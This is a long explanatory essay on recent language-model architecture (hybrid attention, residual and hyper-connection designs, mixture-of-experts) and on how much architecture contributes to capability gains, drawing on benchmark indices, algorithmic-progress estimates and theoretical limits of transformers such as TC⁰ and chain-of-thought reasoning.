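A combines the four vectors into the one the layer takes as input, C sets how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and B mixes the streams with one another. The layer stays the same size, so this adds little arithmetic.

DeepSeek found that plain hyper-connections often made training unstable when it stacked many layers. Mixing repeats at every layer, so a step that enlarged the vectors by 10% would multiply them by about 335 over 61 layers. DeepSeek's constrained version requires every number in the mixing matrix B to be zero or more, and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing then averages the streams and can't enlarge the signal overall. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so this holds at any depth. The program enforces the rule by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

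Moonshot's Attention Residuals instead let a layer choose among earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ α_{l,i} v_i

where v_i is the output of an earlier layer i, or the embedding for i = 0. Softmax produces the weights α from the match between a learned query for layer l and a normalised copy of each earlier output. This is attention across depth instead of across the text.

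Keeping all the earlier outputs takes memory, so K3 uses a block version, which adds outputs normally within a block and applies attention to the block totals. Its 93 layers form eight blocks, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) calculates that a layer applies attention to at most nine vectors. *Attention Residuals* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the method in a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and reports better results on every task evaluated and more even output sizes across the layers.

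### What the Qwen3.8-Next tests found

Developers usually report such changes together, in a finished model. The Qwen team's paper is more informative because it tests many of them separately.

To compare types of attention, the team trained three models on 480 billion tokens, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9 for the model with full attention in every layer, 51.2 for the one with sliding-window attention and 53.8 for the one with Gated DeltaNet.

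Surprisingly, the models with less attention did better. Most of these benchmarks use fairly short texts, so they don't test the weakness of a fixed memory. The Qwen team also warns that the comparison doesn't show which component caused the improvement. The result is still good evidence that replacing three quarters of the attention layers need not harm general ability.

The team then compared ways of connecting layers, using models of the same size trained on 560 billion tokens.

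| Connection between layers | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| Constrained hyper-connections, fixed weights | 1.596 | 52.5 |
| Constrained hyper-connections, weights that depend on the text | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.7 |

Qwen's Gated Residual has four streams but never mixes them, and it sets a separate weight for every number it reads from each stream. The team found that the mixing matrix B added little once reading and writing were flexible enough. Leaving B out also removes the instability that DeepSeek's constraint is meant to prevent. Both designs clearly outperform the ordinary stream, and the difference between them is small.

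In a 20-layer model, the team found that one of the four streams mainly preserved early outputs. The first layer's memory output made up 2% of the input to layer 15's attention in an ordinary network and 14% with Gated Residual. The same split in roles appeared in all five models the team checked.

In a separate test with 28 layers, Gated Residual and the full version of Attention Residuals both reached a loss of 1.762, against 1.789 for the ordinary stream. Each layer produces two outputs, and grouping these outputs into blocks of four raised the loss for Attention Residuals to 1.773, losing about 40% of the gain. K3's blocks hold about 23 outputs each, so K3 may benefit less than it would from the full version, though nobody has published that comparison at its size.

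For several of these choices, loss did not reliably predict test scores. Letting the hyper-connection weights depend on the text lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average score by 2.0 points. A loss reduction ten times as large came with a gain of 1.6 points. Another addition was a lookup table that gives the model an extra vector for each short sequence of tokens. Enlarging the table from 20 to 200 times the size of the ordinary vocabulary lowered the loss from 1.553 to 1.526 and raised scores on Chinese tests, but accuracy on MATH fell from 37.4% to 35.3%.

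Two other problems appeared only after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Letting each layer read only two of the four streams hardly changed the loss or benchmark results during pretraining, but the finished model was clearly worse. Removing the position signal from the full-attention layers also looked harmless before post-training, but afterwards the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. K3 omits this signal from its full-attention layers, so the effect may depend on the rest of the design or on the training.

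The size of the gains also depends on tuning. A larger, 156-billion-parameter version of the new architecture averaged 56.4 on seven benchmarks with the previous Qwen generation's learning rate and batch size, and 60.6 with better ones. That improvement is about as large as Gated DeltaNet's over full attention, so a badly tuned baseline could make a new architecture look much better than it is.

### Are these still transformers?

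DeepSeek says that V4 retains the transformer architecture, which is fair. Every layer still lets tokens exchange information by matching queries with keys, even if it compresses or skips many of the keys.

K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are harder to classify because the 2017 paper presented the transformer as a network that needed no recurrence, and about three quarters of the layers in these models are recurrent, carrying a summary forward from token to token. But they avoid the main fault of older recurrent networks, which had to process tokens one at a time. The update to S is linear, so a program can compute the combined effect of many tokens at once. Codepointer describes code for K3 that processes 16 tokens at a time, which cuts a million sequential steps to 62,500 and turns most of the work into the large matrix multiplications that graphics processors do best.

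Much else has stayed the same since 2017. Each layer still has one part that moves information between tokens and another that processes each token separately, and training still uses every position in a text at once. "Hybrid transformer" is a reasonable name for K3, since most of the design is intact and the remaining attention is needed for something the fixed memory can't do reliably.

As of November 2026, no attention-free model is known to have matched the leading models. K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all use attention, and the companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish enough detail to check whether theirs do. This may be partly because developers have spent less on attention-free models, since there is no public record of one trained with a budget like K3's. But a developer that could drop the remaining attention layers without losing quality would have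 a strong reason to do so, because the cache for those layers still grows with every token.

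## How much of the rise in capability is due to architecture?

Language models have become far more capable since 2023, and their architecture has changed too. But developers also improved their training data, used much more compute and began large-scale reinforcement learning. The public evidence suggests that recent changes in architecture directly explain only a modest part of the rise and matter more for making the other methods cheaper. DeepSeek provides the best test, because its models improved in 2025 about as fast as the world's best while their architecture hardly changed.

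### Two measures of capability

Single benchmarks are poor long-run measures because models soon score close to 100% on them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and predict that the model will score

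σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better 88%. Fitting all the values together lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

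The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

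Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even those can change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models or tests. Another edition gives GPT-4 a score of 126. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A single score also doesn't show how a model's skills differ. Claude models, for example, do better on coding and worse on images than the fit predicts.

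The second measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for software tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, times skilled people on each task and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Globaia puts the frontier in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The estimated pace also depends on the tasks. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on its previous set of tasks.

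Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from the capability index and METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer. Some gap is expected, because METR's testers were new to each task and an experienced employee would have been faster. Still, the time horizon is much better evidence of progress on well-defined tasks than of how much ordinary work a model can take over.

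Both measures track results without identifying their causes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning can train all of these directly. Epoch AI notes that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing matches only loosely, since the first reasoning model came five months later. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, but their method also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

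### What developers disclose

Google's reports on its closed models Gemini 1.5 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025) describe both as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers but don't give the number of parameters or experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) describes the architecture only as a transformer and omits the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The "router" described in the GPT-5 system card (2025) chooses which of several models should answer a user and is unrelated to expert layers. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 4 models (2025) outline the training data and cover safety tests at length, but don't describe the architecture.

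Meta, xAI and OpenAI have released the parameters of some models, so anyone can check their architecture. Meta's Llama 3.1 was dense, but Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open are mixture-of-experts models. So are xAI's Grok-1, which selects two of eight experts for each token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It would be surprising if these companies' closed models were dense, but the open models don't prove that they aren't.

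Everything beyond this is press reporting or guesswork. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and selected two of 16 experts, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Outsiders also estimate model sizes from prices and speed, but a company can set any price, and speed also depends on the hardware and how many users share it.

Without these details, outsiders cannot check a claim that a closed model improved because of its architecture. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company says the model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal test of professional work while generating 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A new architecture, better data or more reinforcement learning could each produce that result.

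### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs 10²³ FLOPs to match a model that took 6 × 10²³, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 6.

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from their capability scores. They assume that

C_m = k log F + b

where F is the model's training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of everything else. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

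exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The gain ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. k is estimated from only four models per family, and because it is in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the result. The value from LLaMA 2 (0.20) gives a gain of 4 times a year, and the value from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) gives 20 times.

The sixfold figure also covers much more than architecture. Since b includes everything except training compute, it rises with better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering. At fixed training compute, everything in b together adds about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total rise of 0.55.

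Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in December 2025 that the rate might be a factor of 60 a year. His figure measures catching up, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. Catching up can be easier than reaching a new level, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Ho's team excluded models trained this way because their stated training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger model.

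Estimates of this kind can't identify which improvements mattered. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements individually by replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser helped most, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Multiplied together, the individual reductions relative to an LSTM, the leading recurrent design before 2017, would come to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes combined reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 because their benefits overlap.

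This is far below the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 estimated by a 2024 study that Ho led. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The first is the move from LSTMs to transformers, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. They extrapolate this to a 352-fold saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical budget in 2023. The second is the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's, which contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total and the transformer alone for 72%.

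On this account, architecture was the largest source of algorithmic progress up to 2023, but nearly all of that progress came from a single invention in 2017. The figure of 352 is uncertain because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in how fast LSTMs improve becomes a large error at 2023 levels of compute. The team also acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

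The team didn't test mixture-of-experts layers and took a factor of 2 for them from the literature, so they account for only a small part of this calculation. With the sevenfold saving that Tian's team measured, the total would be closer to 12,000, though few models before 2024 were as sparse as Tian's.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. If sparse transformers always need half the compute of dense ones, their advantage over dense models never grows. But the same models appear to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because compute budgets keep growing and transformers make better use of the extra compute than LSTMs do. A high annual rate therefore doesn't show that researchers are discovering new methods at that pace.

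In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, whose models it judged to be improving about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI assistance with research caused roughly 80% of the speedup, and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from architecture.

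### One architecture, several releases

DeepSeek published enough about its 2025 models for them to come close to a natural experiment. V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and the same expert layers. The only substantial change to the architecture was the sparse attention in V3.2. The table gives the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, except for V3.1, which has no entry in this edition.

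| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0–138.7 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 142.5–146.8 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 |

The total gain is 13.4 points in just over eleven months, which matches the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. A developer could therefore keep up with the frontier for a year without a new kind of model or a larger one.

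Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning explain the first and largest step. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, and also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone (R1 report, 2025). During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, only about 5% of what V3 had needed.

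DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters, which isolates the effect of test-time compute. DeepSeek reported that it scored 66.3% on AIME 2024 without reasoning and 93.1% with it. The gain still depends on earlier training, because reinforcement learning taught the model to reason usefully at length.

The later gains are harder to attribute to separate causes because DeepSeek increased reinforcement learning and added new data together, without testing them separately. It trained V3.1's base model on another 840 billion tokens, about 6% more text than V3 had seen, and for V3.2 it raised spending on training after pretraining to over 10% of the pretraining cost.

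To test its new sparse attention, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with the same settings as the last version of V3.1, so that attention would be the main difference between them. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. V3.2-Exp was slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (79.9 against 80.7), and slightly better on AIME 2025 (89.3 against 88.4). Sparse attention reduced the computation needed to process long texts and left ability about the same.

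Other pairs of models on the index show a similar benefit from reasoning. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B within a few days of each other. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the ordinary one scored 139.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6, and its later reasoning version scored 146.1. Google's early Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, however, scored within about a point of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

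In DeepSeek's next generation, by contrast, V4-Pro has new attention, new connections between layers, 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2 and more than twice V3's training text, yet it scored only 2.8 points above V3.2, and their intervals overlap. Three months later, an update of the much smaller V4-Flash scored 154.4, five points above V4-Pro. If the update kept Flash's original design, training after the initial release again raised the score more than a larger model did. The index may understate the benefits of V4's architecture, which was designed mainly to make very long texts practical to process.

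### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large model without long reasoning, and scored 137.6. GPT-5, released in August, scored 150.0. Ho and colleagues note that this gap equals about a year of frontier progress. But Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that compute spent after pretraining brought larger gains.

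With Ho's average value of k, the gap is equivalent to about 28 times the training compute. The values for the separate families give between 16 and 106 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with much higher running costs. That would account for about two thirds of the 28-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI has not confirmed either model's size, so a change in architecture could account for some of the rest.

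Models can also do more than before without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in this mode at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. Forecasts based on models up to April 2026 had suggested that these horizons might exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Test-time compute can't explain this gain. Better architecture might, but so might a larger model or better training, and outsiders can't tell which because Astra is closed.

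### What architecture contributes

Ho's figures allow a rough estimate of how much sparsity adds directly. One of their capability units equals about 24 points on the public index. If sparse models need a seventh of the compute, sparsity adds 0.168 × log 7 ≈ 0.33 units, or 8 points. The values of k from the separate families give 6 to 9 points, and a 17-fold saving, the higher estimate for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives 11. The frontier has risen by 52 points since GPT-4, so sparsity would account for about a sixth of the rise, or a fifth at most. This assumes that GPT-4 was dense. If it was already sparse, as press reports said, the direct contribution since 2023 is smaller.

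Sparsity also adds little from year to year. In Tian's law, the saving grows roughly as C^0.10, where C is training compute. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as Gundlach's team assumes, the saving grows by 15% a year, far less than Ho's sixfold estimate for all improvements together. The Qwen team's controlled tests showed that newer forms of attention and layer connections also help, but nobody has measured their effect on models as large as the leading ones.

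Architecture's indirect contribution is probably larger. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write millions of long answers, and users then pay for long reasoning on every question, so a lower cost per token makes both training and use cheaper. Suppose a dense equivalent of V3 needed seven times the arithmetic. Dense models use hardware about twice as efficiently, so it would have needed about 3.5 times the GPU hours. Pretraining would have taken about 10 million GPU hours instead of 2.8 million, and R1's further training about 500,000 instead of 147,000. A rich company could pay for that, but DeepSeek would have had far less compute left for experiments.

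Reasoning doesn't require sparsity. When DeepSeek trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters on R1's answers, it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Reasoning does require a capable base model, and the transformer was crucial to building one. If Gundlach's extrapolation is even roughly right, an LSTM as good as V3's base model would have taken hundreds of times as much compute, and DeepSeek would not have had a base model capable enough for its reinforcement learning.

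## Are there tasks a transformer cannot learn at any size?

A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps almost certainly can't solve some simple problems when the input is long enough, however many parameters or experts it has. Letting it write out those steps removes the limit in principle. Critics have also argued that language models can't produce long answers without error, solve new kinds of problems or learn after deployment. Later results contradict the strongest versions of the first two claims. The third is true of models as companies deploy them today, but it isn't clear that the architecture is the cause.

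### A fixed number of steps

DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs each token through 61 layers before it predicts the next token, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or a million. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it can't start until the previous layer has finished.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and proved that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The most powerful gate in these circuits outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Such gates can count and add, so a fixed number of layers of them can reproduce the weighted averages in attention.

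The proof assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical, so coarse rounding isn't the cause of the limit.

One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is to work out which of five cups in a row ends up first after a list of instructions, each reordering the cups. Following the instructions one at a time takes as many steps as there are instructions. A parallel method merges the instructions in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the list. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the usual conjecture that this problem is outside TC⁰, which would mean that no fixed number of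 rounds is enough for every list.

Nobody has proved that conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input's length. Few computer scientists expect this, but if it were true, the theorem would rule out very little of practical interest.

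The theorem also applies only above a certain input length, which may be very large. If each round of merging took two layers, V4-Pro's 61 layers would allow 30 rounds, enough for about a billion instructions. The limit could matter on shorter inputs for problems with no known way to merge steps. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is checking whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is consistent. Each conclusion may depend on the one before it, so a chain of several hundred deductions could be too long for 61 layers.

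Adding experts doesn't help. Going from 384 experts to 896 makes a layer wider, but the selected experts still run side by side in a single step. The proof covers such layers because it puts only a mild limit on the memory needed to compute the feed-forward part. (Sparse models' weaker reasoning at equal loss needs a different explanation, since the models in Nakamura's experiments all had 16 layers.)

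Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, the parallelism that lets developers train transformers on so much text also limits what transformers can compute. Merrill and other colleagues proved in 2024 that state-space models such as Mamba, which look recurrent, are also limited to TC⁰.

### Written steps add depth

The theorem doesn't cover a transformer that writes out its reasoning, because each new token becomes input to the first layer. A thousand tokens of reasoning can give V4-Pro up to 61,000 sequential layers of computation. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each step needs only the latest order and the next instruction.

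*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small at best. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

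In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, and attention finds the last symbol written at the current place on the tape. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

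A solution that exists in principle can still be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can check whether a route exists through a network of one-way links, but the number of steps it needs is proportional to the square of the input's length. Ignoring constant factors, an input of 10,000 tokens would require writing 100 million tokens, a hundred times the longest text Kimi K3 accepts. At K3's output price, this would cost about $1,500.

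### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token, which adds sequential steps without adding parameters or written text. With a fixed number of passes, its depth is still fixed, so it can solve problems outside TC⁰ only if longer inputs get more passes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises proofs that looping can match written reasoning with the same number of iterations, and can do more when that number grows only logarithmically with input length. This is plausible because each pass updates every position at once, while each written step adds a single token.

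Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a pass in practice. They trained 116 models whose tokens all went through 20 layers of computation, with a shared block that ran once, twice, four times or eight times. They then fitted

L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B / D^β

where N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated block, N_once is the number outside it, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks. If it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes make a block worth about 1.9 times its parameters but take four times the computation. A 410-million-parameter model with four passes performed like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, and cost as much to train as one with a billion.

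Looping looks more useful when models are judged on reasoning rather than loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a comparison in which looped models did about as well on reasoning as ordinary models of the same computational depth, but much worse on memorisation. Experts help more with memorisation than with reasoning, so the two ideas might work well together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, tested ways of combining them in models with 554 million parameters. One layer of 64 experts, run 16 times, reached a loss 0.012 lower than eight layers of 8 experts each, run twice. Both models had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of expert computation, so the gain came from giving the router more experts to choose from at each step.

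Very small looped models have done well on puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests described below, reports that a recursive model with about 7 million parameters scored roughly 45% on the first version of its test and 8% on the second. But the largest published looped language models have only about 3 billion parameters, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that their gains from extra passes at test time are unreliable. So it is too early to say whether looping could replace written reasoning in a large model.

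### What training finds

All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. Whether training will find those parameters is a separate question, and work on multiplication shows how different the answers can be.

In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied how well transformers combine simple steps into a longer calculation. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell as calculations needed more steps that depended on earlier ones. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems, it learned to solve problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that transformers match pieces of a problem to calculations seen in training instead of learning a general procedure.

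A year later, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, to multiply without writing out any steps. Ordinary training failed beyond four-digit numbers. They then trained it with every step written out and removed the steps a few at a time. The same network learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, so the training method, rather than the architecture, had caused the earlier failure.

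A transformer that could in principle carry out a long procedure may never learn it, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until some attempt succeeds. The theory doesn't show which procedures a transformer will learn in training.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 onwards that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

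(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 steps it is less than 0.005%.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if errors are independent and can't be corrected. Suppose the model checks its work and repairs 95% of its mistakes. The effective error rate falls to 0.005%, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises to 95%. If the model instead makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the chance is about 99.7%. Also, many tokens can't ruin an answer, because there is more than one good way to phrase it.

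Real errors aren't independent, and this can make matters worse. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that models made more mistakes when their input already contained some of their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length did not.

LeCun's picture is partly right for any one model, because errors do accumulate over a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in 2025 that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure per minute fairly well. On that pattern, a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 48-hour ones. But the risk has fallen quickly in newer models, so accumulating errors don't set a fixed limit on the length of a task. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 180 times as long as GPT-4's, which would mean a failure rate about 180 times lower.

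### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

In "The Illusion of Thinking", reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored close to zero on harder ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The paper interprets these results as evidence of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

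Alex Lawsen published a half-joking reply, with Claude Opus as co-author, that contained some errors but made two good points. The team had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. The longest Hanoi answers also couldn't fit within the 64,000-token limit, since 15 discs take 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move.

Neither point fully explains the failures. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with only solvable river crossings, the models handled cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about 8 discs, well within the token limit. Compounding error could explain much of this, since a model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would complete the 255 moves needed for 8 discs in fewer than half of its attempts. Compounding error would not explain why the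 models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated attempts. This is strong evidence against the idea that compounding error makes such tasks impossible. However, the researchers supplied the method and divided the task themselves, so the result isn't evidence that a model would have found this solution alone.

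### New kinds of puzzle

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a new skill, and he thinks language models are skilled mainly at tasks that resemble their training data. He has called them a dead end for general intelligence (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that are new to the model and that ordinary people can solve.

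In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. At the end of 2025 ARC Prize reported a best score of 24% in its competition, which limits computing costs, and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. For each level, the score is

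(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. A model that takes 14 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 51%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed to finish.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense older material. The table shows the two kinds of result separately.

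| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

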